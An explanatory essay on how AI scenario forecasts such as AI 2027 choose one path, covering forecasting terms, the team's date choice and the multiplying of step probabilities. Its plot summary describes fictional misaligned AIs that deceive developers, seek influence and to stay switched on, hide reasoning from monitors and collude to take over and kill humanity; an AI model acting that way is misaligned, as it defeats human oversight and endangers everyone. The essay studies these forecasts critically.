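# How scenario forecasts of AI choose one path among many, and what evidence the choice needs

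## What a scenario forecast is, and what it leaves out

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story about how events might unfold that its authors offer at least partly as a prediction. It describes actors, their decisions and a sequence of events, so readers can follow how one development might lead to the next, whereas most forecasts consist of a number or a date. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun writing scenario forecasts in recent years. A prominent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* describes, much of it month by month, how a fictional American company builds AI systems that surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

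A scenario forecast has to follow a single course of events, even though its author thinks many are possible. Someone who has thought hard about when a technology will arrive usually gives a little probability to next year, more to the few years after that, and a large remainder to "much later, or never". The story can show only one of these outcomes, and readers can't tell from it how much probability its author gives to the others. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge in their introduction to *AI 2027* that they wanted to be concrete and quantitative, which meant depicting one of many possible futures.

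### The basic terms

Suppose a client asks a builder how her kitchen renovation will go, and the builder answers with a story. The crew strips the room on 4 March, the electrician finds bad wiring two days later, the cabinets arrive a week late, and the family cooks its first meal there on 10 May.

The *possibility space* is the set of all courses the job could take, including those that nobody has thought of. A *path* is one fully specified course of events, and the builder has described one. A *core claim* is a feature on which the story's message depends. If the client mainly wants to know whether she can give a party in June, the only core claim is that the kitchen will be ready by the end of May. The wiring and the cabinets are *details*, because the builder could replace them with a burst pipe and a sick plumber without changing the client's plans. All the paths that share the core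 claim, whatever their details, make up a *region* of the possibility space. The builder can be fairly confident that the job will stay within this region and still be almost certain that the path is wrong somewhere.

*Grain* is how finely a forecaster divides the possibilities. If asked for the most likely month, the builder might name May and give it a 40% chance. If asked for the most likely day, he might name 10 May and give it 3%. Both are his "most likely" answers, but people should rely on the first far more than the second. Calling an outcome the most likely therefore means little unless readers know which alternatives the forecaster compared it with.

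### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The builder could have answered in other ways, such as with a *probability forecast*, which attaches a number to an outcome, such as a 70% chance that the kitchen will be ready by the end of May. The number leaves out how the outcome comes about. This kind of forecast is close to the older technical sense of the word. According to the encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, Eric Jantsch defined forecasting in 1967 as a probabilistic statement about the future, made with relatively high confidence.

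A *conditional projection* has the form "if X, then Y". For example, a builder might say that if the cabinets ship by 1 April, the kitchen will be ready by mid-May. He is committing to the link between the two events, but not to the shipping date. Policy analysts often want this kind of statement most. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how AI timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices.

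An *exploratory scenario* is a story that its author claims could happen and is worth thinking about, even if the author thinks it quite unlikely. The textbook section *Scenario Forecasting* contrasts this approach with methods that aim at a likely outcome, since each scenario may have a low probability and planners usually look at several, such as a best, a middle and a worst case. The textbook calls this practice "scenario-based forecasting", which can be confusing because a planner who writes a worst case is not predicting it.

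From here on, a *scenario forecast* means a forecast that tells a story, as an exploratory scenario does, but aims to predict accurately, as a probability forecast does. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to ask them how likely their story is. The writer of a purely exploratory scenario can decline that question. A text can be only partly a scenario forecast, though. *AI 2027* has two endings that branch from the same point, and it presents the more hopeful one as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from there, which is closer to a conditional projection.

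### From Kahn to Kokotajlo

The planners who invented the modern scenario did not mean it as a forecast. Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND began using scenarios in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and denies that it is a predictive device. He argues that analysts who stay with abstractions study no details, because no particular set seems especially worth studying, though even a few arbitrarily chosen cases would teach them a good deal. He values plausibility but warns against considering only the most probable situations,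 since history tends to produce events that most observers would have found implausible. He also concedes that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach and adapted it for business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that his first attempt, at Shell's French company, mechanically crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). The four resulting scenarios didn't help managers make any decisions. By 1972 his team was asking how each oil-producing country would behave if it followed its own interest, and had sorted its scenarios into two families, one in which oil supply was disrupted in 1975 and another in which enough energy remained available. One scenario in the second family required three extremely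 unlikely things to happen together. Wack's team included it because it was so unlikely, to make executives see what their business-as-usual plans assumed.

Wack refused to put probabilities on any of this. Millett explains that he thought numbers would make scenarios look like the statistical forecasts he wanted managers to stop leaning on. Harvard Business Review (2013) goes further, and describes Shell-style planning as never really having been about predicting the future. Wack's own account fits that description only in part. He reports that his team judged the first family the more likely, and that by 1973 it regarded a sharp rise in oil prices as certain, with only the timing, the size and the reactions still open. He called such developments "predetermined elements", and compared them to a flood: once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, one knows that the water will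 reach Rishikesh in about two days and Benares some days later. There are seldom enough of these elements, he added, to support a single-line forecast. In the terms above, he was confident of a region and declined to pick a path. The crisis came in the autumn of 1973, well before the date in his scenarios, and the core claim survived the error. (He was writing twelve years after the event, and his certainty may have grown in the telling.)

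*What 2026 looks like* is a clear example of the step from exploring to predicting. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote it in August 2021 for a workshop on short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year to 2026. Wack's generation at Shell had turned scenarios into descriptions of a future state, with little interest in the steps that led there. Kokotajlo returned to Kahn's sequence of events but dropped Kahn's disclaimer. He wanted the story to be as realistic as he could make it, and complained that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it.

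Kokotajlo nonetheless claimed only that he knew of no similarly detailed story that was clearly more plausible to him. Such stories could still all be very improbable. He said that in many places he wrote something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his account. Some events came earlier than he had forecast. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, which praises the 2021 story warmly, notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and that AI beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025.

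### Mode, median and cumulative probability

Dates cause much of the trouble in reading scenario forecasts, because the question "when do you expect it?" has more than one correct answer. For example, an invented forecaster might hold the following beliefs about when a technical milestone will arrive.

| Arrival of the milestone | Probability | Cumulative probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
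| Before 2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 13% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% |
| 2029 | 10% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | n/a |

The *mode* is the single most probable value. At the grain of one year it is 2027, with 20%. The last row is twice as large, but it lumps together a long run of years and the chance that the milestone never arrives. The *cumulative probability* for a date is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then, and one finds it by adding up the rows: 2 + 13 + 20 gives 35% by the end of 2027. The *median* is the date at which this running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2028. (An average date does not exist for this forecaster, since "never" has no date to average in.)

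So the forecaster can say, without contradiction, that 2027 is the most likely year, that the milestone probably won't arrive by the end of 2027, and that it has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. New evidence can also change one of these figures without changing another. If she learns something that shifts five percentage points from 2028 to "later or never", her median moves to the middle of 2029, assuming she spreads the 10% for 2029 evenly over its months, but her modal year is still 2027.

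A forecaster with these beliefs could set the milestone in 2027, a year to which she gives a 20% chance, or at her median, in the last weeks of 2028, a year to which she gives a 15% chance. She should not expect either story to come true, and a reader who sees only the finished story cannot tell how she chose the date. The difference between the most likely year and the median matters for *AI 2027*. Alexander gave his introduction the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

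### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. They impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary jobs. OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for the leading American developer, uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. China, short of chips, pools its researchers and computing power, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By September a successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it, and it works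 against the developers. Researchers notice warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press in October. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, artificial superintelligence arrives by December, the American and Chinese AIs secretly strike a bargain, and in mid-2030 the successor they designed together wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can monitor and builds a superintelligence that serves the committee, which then holds power over everyone's future and uses it largely well.

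Separating this plot's core claims from its details takes some judgement. The 6–4 vote is clearly a detail, but it is less clear whether the date is one. The nearest thing to an official list of core claims is the eight takeaways on the summary page of *AI 2027*. The title contains a year, but only two of the eight headline statements do. These are that companies may automate AI research by 2027, and that no American project is on track to be secure against theft by foreign states by then. The others, such as the claim that a race between nations will lead developers to cut corners on safety, could hold just as well in 2032.

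The structure of the race is a harder case. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts with two strong American rivals only one month behind, because the real industry looked more like that at the start of 2026. The group evidently thought this difference was large enough to need a new scenario.

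The team could therefore have written many different stories from the same beliefs, and it published this one. Did it say why it chose this path over the others, and does the evidence support those reasons?

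## How AI 2027 chose its path

The team explained its choices in several places. The introduction to *AI 2027* describes how the group wrote the story, and Alexander's launch post gives a reason for the year. The fullest account came in August 2026, sixteen months after the launch, when Eli Lifland, one of the three full-time authors, discussed the project in episode 50 of the interview podcast AXRP. He was recalling decisions up to two and a half years old, and says more than once that he has forgotten something. His memory mostly agrees with the dated records, but the records deserve more weight where both exist.

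### Writing forwards, twice

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, as he had written his 2021 story, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. In 2021 Kokotajlo had criticised other authors for writing towards a particular ending, and he and his colleagues say in *AI 2027* that they weren't doing this. But they already knew how the first draft had ended when they wrote the second, so they can't have approached it with quite as open a mind.

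Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the three worked on it for roughly nine more months. Lifland credits Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Romeo Dean worked part time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

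More than 100 people also commented on AI 2027, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the parts of governments, companies and other actors and decided what each would do next. Running these games forced the scenario's writers to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss advanced AI. Such games are good for finding moves that a writer has missed, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely an outcome is, because the organisers choose the starting position and 25 games is a small sample.

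### As plausible as possible, at a chosen level of detail

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland whether readers should have taken the story as a plausible outcome, the most likely one or the median one. Lifland replied that the team wanted it to be "as plausible as possible" given the amount of detail it contained. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable even when improbable, because they make people work out what would happen. So the team decided to write a detailed story and then looked for a plausible one, rather than looking for the most likely thing it could say about the future.

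Max Harms, a sympathetic reviewer, describes the method a little differently in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Harms, 2025), an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes it as going step by step and imagining the most plausible next event. Lifland thinks a story built purely this way would contain too few surprises. But he concedes that the team never settled exactly what it was optimising for, and he suspects the finished scenario still has too few strange events.

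In practice, AI 2027 uses different standards for different parts of its story. For the high-level features, such as whether the AIs end up misaligned and how far the government gets involved, the team tried to choose what they thought most likely. They chose the date the same way, though Lifland leaves open whether "most likely" there meant the median or the mode. They then filled in the details, knowing that each one would probably turn out to be wrong.

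Lifland gives the AIs' goals as an example. The team had already decided that the AIs would be misaligned, but still had to choose specific goals for them. They listed hypotheses and picked the one that seemed most likely, that the AIs would adopt *instrumentally convergent* goals as ends in themselves. These are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as gaining knowledge, resources and influence, or avoiding shutdown. In the story, an AI in training first gathers information and resources because they help it complete its tasks. Reasoning back to that purpose each time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. By the time of Agent-4, the AI's goals are to keep doing research, keep gaining influence and stay switched on, and it cares almost nothing about what humans prefer.

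Lifland recalls giving this hypothesis "maybe 10% or 20%", though he has forgotten the exact figure. It was the best single guess on their list, but still probably false. An AI with some other unintended goal might also deceive its developers and seize control, so the chance that events follow the broad course the story needs is higher than 10% or 20%, but we can't work out how much higher from Lifland's figure.

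Some details are harder to replace. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's new model stops writing out its reasoning in words and instead passes itself long lists of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese" and discusses what might happen if companies never adopt it. AIs might think in an efficient artificial language, or developers might train the written reasoning to look nice until the models learn to pass subtle messages in innocent-looking text. Either could replace neuralese in the plot. But *AI 2027* also says that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, in which case people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The plot can therefore do without neuralese, but it depends on the core claim that the AI's reasoning will be hard to read.

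### Why 2027

The scenario's date was based on Kokotajlo's beliefs. Lifland remembers that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began to write, and the written record supports him. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists the two men's past statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Work on the first draft began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. (Alexander dates the start of the project to the summer of 2024, but Kokotajlo's median was the same then.) Lifland says Kokotajlo thought that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks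 might be enough.

It is less clear that the pace of the whole story matched Kokotajlo's median, because the story goes from AGI to superintelligence within the same year. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been as late as 2030, though he isn't sure. If so, the story's last part of 2027 was faster than Kokotajlo's median even at the start.

AI 2027's timeline was faster than that of Lifland, who drafted the first version. In January 2024 he reported a median of 2038 for AGI, which gave it only an even chance of arriving within fourteen years. The team was writing out Kokotajlo's view, and didn't average its members' forecasts to get the date.

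In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, but *AI 2027* kept its original dates. Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and adds in brackets that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland also says that moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making progress after the automation of coding twice as fast or twice as slow, would have taken a great deal of work. That is plausible, since each period was written as a continuation of the one before, and changing the date of one breakthrough would have meant revising everything after it.

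Kokotajlo chose 2027 when it was his median, but by publication the team was defending it as his mode. The team therefore did not choose the year by finding the peak of a finished probability distribution. This was not improper, and setting the story a year later would probably have left its message intact.

These were the authors' forecasts by April 2025. The superhuman coder figures come from *AI 2027* and a comment by Lifland under *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The AGI figures come from the record that AI Futures Project published later.

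| | Superhuman coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| When it arrives in the story | March 2027 | By December 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median | Early 2028 | 2028 |
| Lifland's median | About 2030 | About 2031 |
| Medians among the scenario's authors | 2028 to 2030 | n/a |
| Modal years among the scenario's authors | 2027 to 2028 | n/a |

Kokotajlo's median of early 2028 implies that he gave a superhuman coder somewhat less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the others gave it a lower chance still. Alexander says that he and the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s for the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AIs rapidly improve AI, and that they also expected automation to go more slowly. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would leave about four-fifths of the probability on slower paths. That figure is imprecise,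 because he doesn't say whose forecast he means, and the story is much closer to the middle of Kokotajlo's range than to the middle of Lifland's. Still, Harms was right to point out that nobody on the team seemed to expect things to go as fast as the scenario depicts.

### The speed after the first milestone

AI 2027 applied a different standard to *takeoff*, the stretch between the automation of coding and superintelligence. In the story, five months separate the superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher, which surpasses people at every cognitive task in AI research. To forecast this gap, AI 2027 estimated that humans working alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to make the same advance. It then assumed that AI would multiply the speed of research by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end. The work would take a little over eight months at a constant 5 times normal speed, and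 less than two at a constant 25 times. With the multiplier rising exponentially from 5 to 25, it would take about four months.

On this step, the story is slightly slower than the team's median. *AI 2027* describes its overall pace of progress in 2027 as roughly the team's median guess, and says that progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

But these forecasts assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland explains on AXRP that he expects an early start and a fast takeoff to go together. If companies automate coding soon, it must have taken less computing power and less new research than many people feared, and the remaining steps would probably take less as well. If coding is not automated until 2035, the remaining steps would probably take more. By choosing an early year, the team therefore also chose a fairly fast takeoff, even though it set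 the speed near its median forecast for such a year. A reader who accepts the speed but doubts the date, or the reverse, is also disagreeing with the reasoning that connects the two.

### Which came first, the story or the research?

The group published *AI 2027* with research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AIs' goals and security. Filan asked Lifland whether the group had done this research first and then written a story to illustrate the results. Lifland's answer depended on the supplement.

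The team did much of its work on computing power early and used the results in the scenario. It could easily adjust these numbers later, since somewhat more or fewer chips rarely changed what the characters did. The team also listed hypotheses while considering what goals its AIs should have. That list grew into the supplement on goals, and the team used the most likely one in the story.

Lifland and his colleagues did the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when changing the story had become expensive. The takeoff forecast did influence where the milestones fell in relation to one another. Otherwise, he says, these two supplements were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, and the authors did not work out a result and then copy it into the scenario. This limits what a reader can conclude from them. The timelines supplement may contain good reasons to think that 2027 was a plausible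 year, but the team had picked the year before it wrote those reasons down in that form. (How good the reasons are is a separate matter from when the team wrote them.)

Work on the timelines forecast changed the minds of both Kokotajlo and Lifland, which suggests that it did more than justify a decision already made. Kokotajlo said in February 2025 that his main reason for moving from 2027 to 2028 was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing for the forecast, although he suspected that signs of a slowdown in AI training had prepared him to accept it. Lifland moved to earlier dates. By mid-2024 he had gone from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In December he moved to 2032, after early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and AIs scored higher than he would have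 guessed on a test of research engineering. By April 2025 two variants of the model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he settled on 2031 for AGI. He chose a later date than the model's because he gave some weight to the possibility that it was flawed or left something out.

The two men's forecasts began eleven years apart and ended three years apart, partly because of the modelling. It made Kokotajlo less confident in the story's date and his co-author more open to it, but the date stayed the same. The scenario published in April 2025 therefore matched Kokotajlo's median from January better than it matched anyone's median at the time.

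### Why there are two endings

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote and wrote the slowdown ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending took several attempts, and they still considered the race ending more likely.

Looking back, Lifland gives several reasons for the second ending, after hesitating over which had mattered most. The team thought it useful to imagine what it would look like for things to go well, because comparing the two branches shows which decisions matter. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of catastrophe than they were, and they hoped to appeal to a wider range of readers. These last two reasons concern the audience and would have applied even if the team had learned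 nothing from writing the branch.

The authors learned something from writing AI 2027, mostly from an ending they couldn't make work. In the published slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses for only a few months, which turns out to be long enough to make its AIs safe. For a while the authors tried to write an ending that would still go well if making the AIs safe took much longer. Every attempt required assumptions about international politics that they found hard to believe, so they settled for a story in which people get lucky. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in several places than it should, and says all the authors would accept at least that the people in the published ending could not have been confident of success.

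Harms is harsher. He calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and thinks the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", though he accepts that the AI 2027 team did not mean it to be realistic in the same way. His disagreement with the team may be smaller than it sounds, because both think the slowdown requires a lot of luck. It is harder to say how much the failed drafts prove. If several informed people try for some time to write a credible route to a long pause and can't, that is some evidence that such routes are rare. But it is also evidence about the writers, who were working with a fixed starting point, a close race with China, and only the political moves they could think of.

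### Likelihood, storytelling and convenience

AI 2027 chose its path for three kinds of reasons. The first is likelihood, which was the basis for the broad outline, including misaligned AIs and a government that becomes closely involved, and for the choice among hypotheses about what the AIs want. These are judgements, and a critic can challenge them directly by offering a different probability.

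The team made other choices because a story needs specifics. The story required the AIs to have a particular goal, for example, although the team chose which one by likelihood. The way humanity dies depended more fully on the needs of the story. Lifland says that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the outcome is overdetermined, and the biological weapon is just the mechanism the team specified. Late in the story the AIs are better strategists than any human, and the team compares forecasting their moves to predicting those of a much stronger chess player. The team could have said only that such AIs would find some way to win, but thought that much of the project's value would be lost without the specifics. Showing that the weapon is implausible therefore does not weaken the forecast much, unless the other ways for such AIs to get rid of people are implausible too.

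A choice that helps the storytelling can also affect the substance of a forecast. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and also puts it well ahead of its rivals. Harms understands why, but objects that the leading companies were much closer together and that competition between them is a large part of the story. Using a fictional name doesn't make the scenario less accurate, but OpenBrain's lead is a claim about the world, and readers can easily accept both without noticing the difference.

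Convenience explains the least about AI 2027's path, but it affected the most visible choice, the date. It kept the team from reworking the date and the pace of takeoff once the later forecasts were ready. Alexander cites likelihood and convenience in the same sentence as reasons for the date, and they are hard to separate because the year Kokotajlo thought most likely was also the one that required no rewriting. If his most likely year had moved to 2028 along with his median, the team would have had to choose between likelihood and convenience, and its decision would have shown how much each counted.

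## Why a detailed path is improbable, and the likeliest steps can mislead

When the AI 2027 team chose what it thought likely, it usually judged one feature of the story at a time. But a story made of likely features usually isn't likely as a whole, and it becomes less likely with every uncertain step or detail the author adds.

### Multiplying the steps

The *chain rule* gives the probability that several events all happen. For three events, A, B and C, it is:

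P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The *conditional probability* P(B given A) is how likely B would be if A had happened. If the kitchen cabinets have an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the crew has a 90% chance of fitting them within a week if they do, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. No factor can exceed 1, so adding an event to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

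Suppose a forecaster writes a scenario with ten core steps and gives each an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. She then adds five details to make the story vivid, such as the month in which a memo leaks and the count in a committee vote. Each has a 20% chance given everything before it. The chance of the complete story is now about 0.003%, or one in 29,000.

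The 11% is the probability of the region, meaning all the paths on which the ten core steps happen. The 0.003% is the probability of one path, or strictly of a small bundle of paths, since even this story leaves most of the world undescribed. Objecting to the 0.003% is a weak criticism, because any story this detailed has a tiny probability, including the one that will turn out to be true. It is fairer to challenge the 11%, since the scenario's message would still hold if all five details were wrong.

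Showing that each step is plausible doesn't show that all of them are plausible together. Here each step has an 80% chance of happening, but the region as a whole has only about a 10% chance. For the region to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

Whether 11% is a bad result also depends on the alternatives. If there are a dozen equally specific ones, the 11% region could still be the most probable. "It will take longer than that" is more probable than almost any specific forecast, but only because it covers so many different futures.

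### The sceptics' sum

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the AI 2027 story a "house of improbable longshots" in which every later development depends on an earlier one arriving on time, starting with AI agents that greatly help AI researchers by the end of 2025. He thinks a serious analysis would have given a probability to each longshot, such as making AI reliable, inventing neuralese, particular political choices, the motives of future machines, and humans going down without a fight.

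Marcus then makes his own estimate. He supposes that the scenario needs eight conditions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. Treating them as independent for simplicity, he gets 0.05⁸, or about one in 25 billion. He concludes that the chance of the race ending's last scene, in which AIs keep bioengineered human-like creatures much as people keep dogs, is indistinguishable from zero.

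Marcus is right that the probabilities of conditions that must all hold multiply, but his result depends almost entirely on the 5% he gives each one. At 50% each, the result would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. He gives reasons to doubt several of the steps, but no reason to keep the figure at 5% once the earlier steps have succeeded. His list also mixes core claims with replaceable details such as neuralese.

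Delay raises a similar problem. Marcus writes in one place that a late step would push the timeline back, and in another that the whole scenario fails if any step does. A breakthrough that arrives three years late refutes a forecast about 2027, but it may barely weaken core claims that don't depend on the year.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the standard reply to calculations like this one. He called the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a critic lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number that reflects the method more than the outcome. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination.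 Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most 2% overall.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. According to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at most an even chance at the fifth. Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but people find it hard to imagine a surprise fully enough to change their minds as much as the real event would.

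When the steps in a forecast depend on the same unknown, multiplying their separate probabilities can greatly understate the chance of the whole path. Suppose a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI research responds well to more computing power, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening. In the other, research keeps running into obstacles, and each step has a 65% chance. She will therefore give any single step an 80% chance. But each success is evidence that she lives in the easier world, so once four steps have succeeded, the fifth has a chance of about 90%. The probability of all ten is about 31%, nearly three times the 11% she would get by multiplying the ten separate 80% chances together.

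Critics also tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump collected enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. In the earlier example, each of the forecaster's ten core steps had a true conditional probability of 80%. If half of the failures have a substitute, such as a different technique that does the same job, the chance of getting past each stage rises to 90%, and the chance of getting past all ten rises from 11% to 35%.

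Finally, people tend to give middling probabilities, so their estimate for a whole path depends on how many steps they divide it into. Someone who splits each of the ten steps in two should give each half about 89%, to keep the chance of both at 80%. If she instead gives each of the twenty halves 80%, because that feels comfortable for anything uncertain, her estimate for the same path falls from 11% to 1%.

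Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason in this way. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) says he thinks that goes too far. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work as an especially bad example. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he could see only one main route from freezing to revival. He admits that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough, and that an early version of his estimate had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

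Kaufman's best evidence comes from business. To estimate how many people will go from first contact with a product to a purchase, companies often multiply the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A company can often base those rates on counts of how many people who reached one step went on to the next, but nobody has such counts for the automation of AI research. The business example therefore supports the method of multiplying, but it gives little reason to trust the numbers that a critic or forecaster multiplies.

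### Who is right about the product

Harms, who reviewed AI 2027, has also argued about a calculation of this kind. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone by assigning probabilities to five ways humanity could escape: never building superintelligence (10%), getting aligned AI by default (70%), solving alignment with better methods (70%), shutting dangerous systems down after a near miss (60%) and AI being unable to defeat humanity (20%). Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

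The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of escaping disaster had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms objects that the blogger sometimes fell back on a general sense of uncertainty instead of imagining the specific world he had reached. As an example, Harms imagines someone who assumes that superintelligence arrives, then gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving it in each of the next hundred years, simply because 99% feels reasonable for a year like 2093. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. Disaster looks likely this time because the person has divided survival, rather than disaster, into stages.

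Harms also names routes to disaster that the five stages miss. A person could use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, one rogue system could threaten everyone while most others behave well, or people could gradually lose power because they have to compete with machines. (The blogger estimates misuse separately, at 8%.) The 2.6% is therefore an estimate for one group of routes, not for disaster as a whole. Missing routes aren't evidence that the blogger's conditional probabilities are too low, so Harms has to argue that stage by stage, as he does in most of his essay.

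Listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error, which is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky criticized. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the outcome has about a 10% chance. Someone who gives each route 5% because that sounds modest gets about 40%.

The sceptics are right to multiply probabilities when every listed step is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. They also have a good point against any author who argues for an early breakthrough and for fast progress afterwards but never asks how likely the two are together. Yudkowsky's reply works when the steps have substitutes or when one cause drives several of them. But success doesn't always make further success more likely. If a company fixes faults only after they cause trouble, the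 fact that it has fixed three is a poor reason to expect it to prevent a fourth.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps doesn't settle how likely its region is, and neither does calling the calculation a fallacy. Someone who thinks the product is too low has to say which conditional probability should be higher or which route is missing. It also helps to break the opposite outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. If the scenario's region and the opposite outcome each come out at 1%, the numbers are wrong, because the two must add up to 100%.

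### The likeliest next event

A forecaster still has to choose a path, even though any detailed path is improbable. An obvious method is to write down what is most likely to happen next, then repeat. The result is the *step-by-step mode*. The smaller of its two weaknesses is that it may not be the most probable path overall.

Suppose a company has a 60% chance of releasing a new model in spring and a 40% chance of delaying it. After a release, four public reactions are equally likely, so each path through a release has a 15% chance. After a delay, there is a 90% chance of a quiet summer, so that path has a 36% chance. A writer who picks the most likely event at each step will choose the release and end up on a 15% path instead of the 36% one.

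The larger problem is that even the most probable path can be very unusual. On AXRP, Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include it. But over the 33 months from AI 2027's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it never happens is 0.97^33, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that it happens at least once.

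Many kinds of surprise are possible, including wars, market crashes, scandals and sudden technical advances. If ten independent kinds each had a 3% chance every month, a forecaster should expect about ten surprises in 33 months. The chance of none in that time, as in a story without surprises, would be about one in 23,000.

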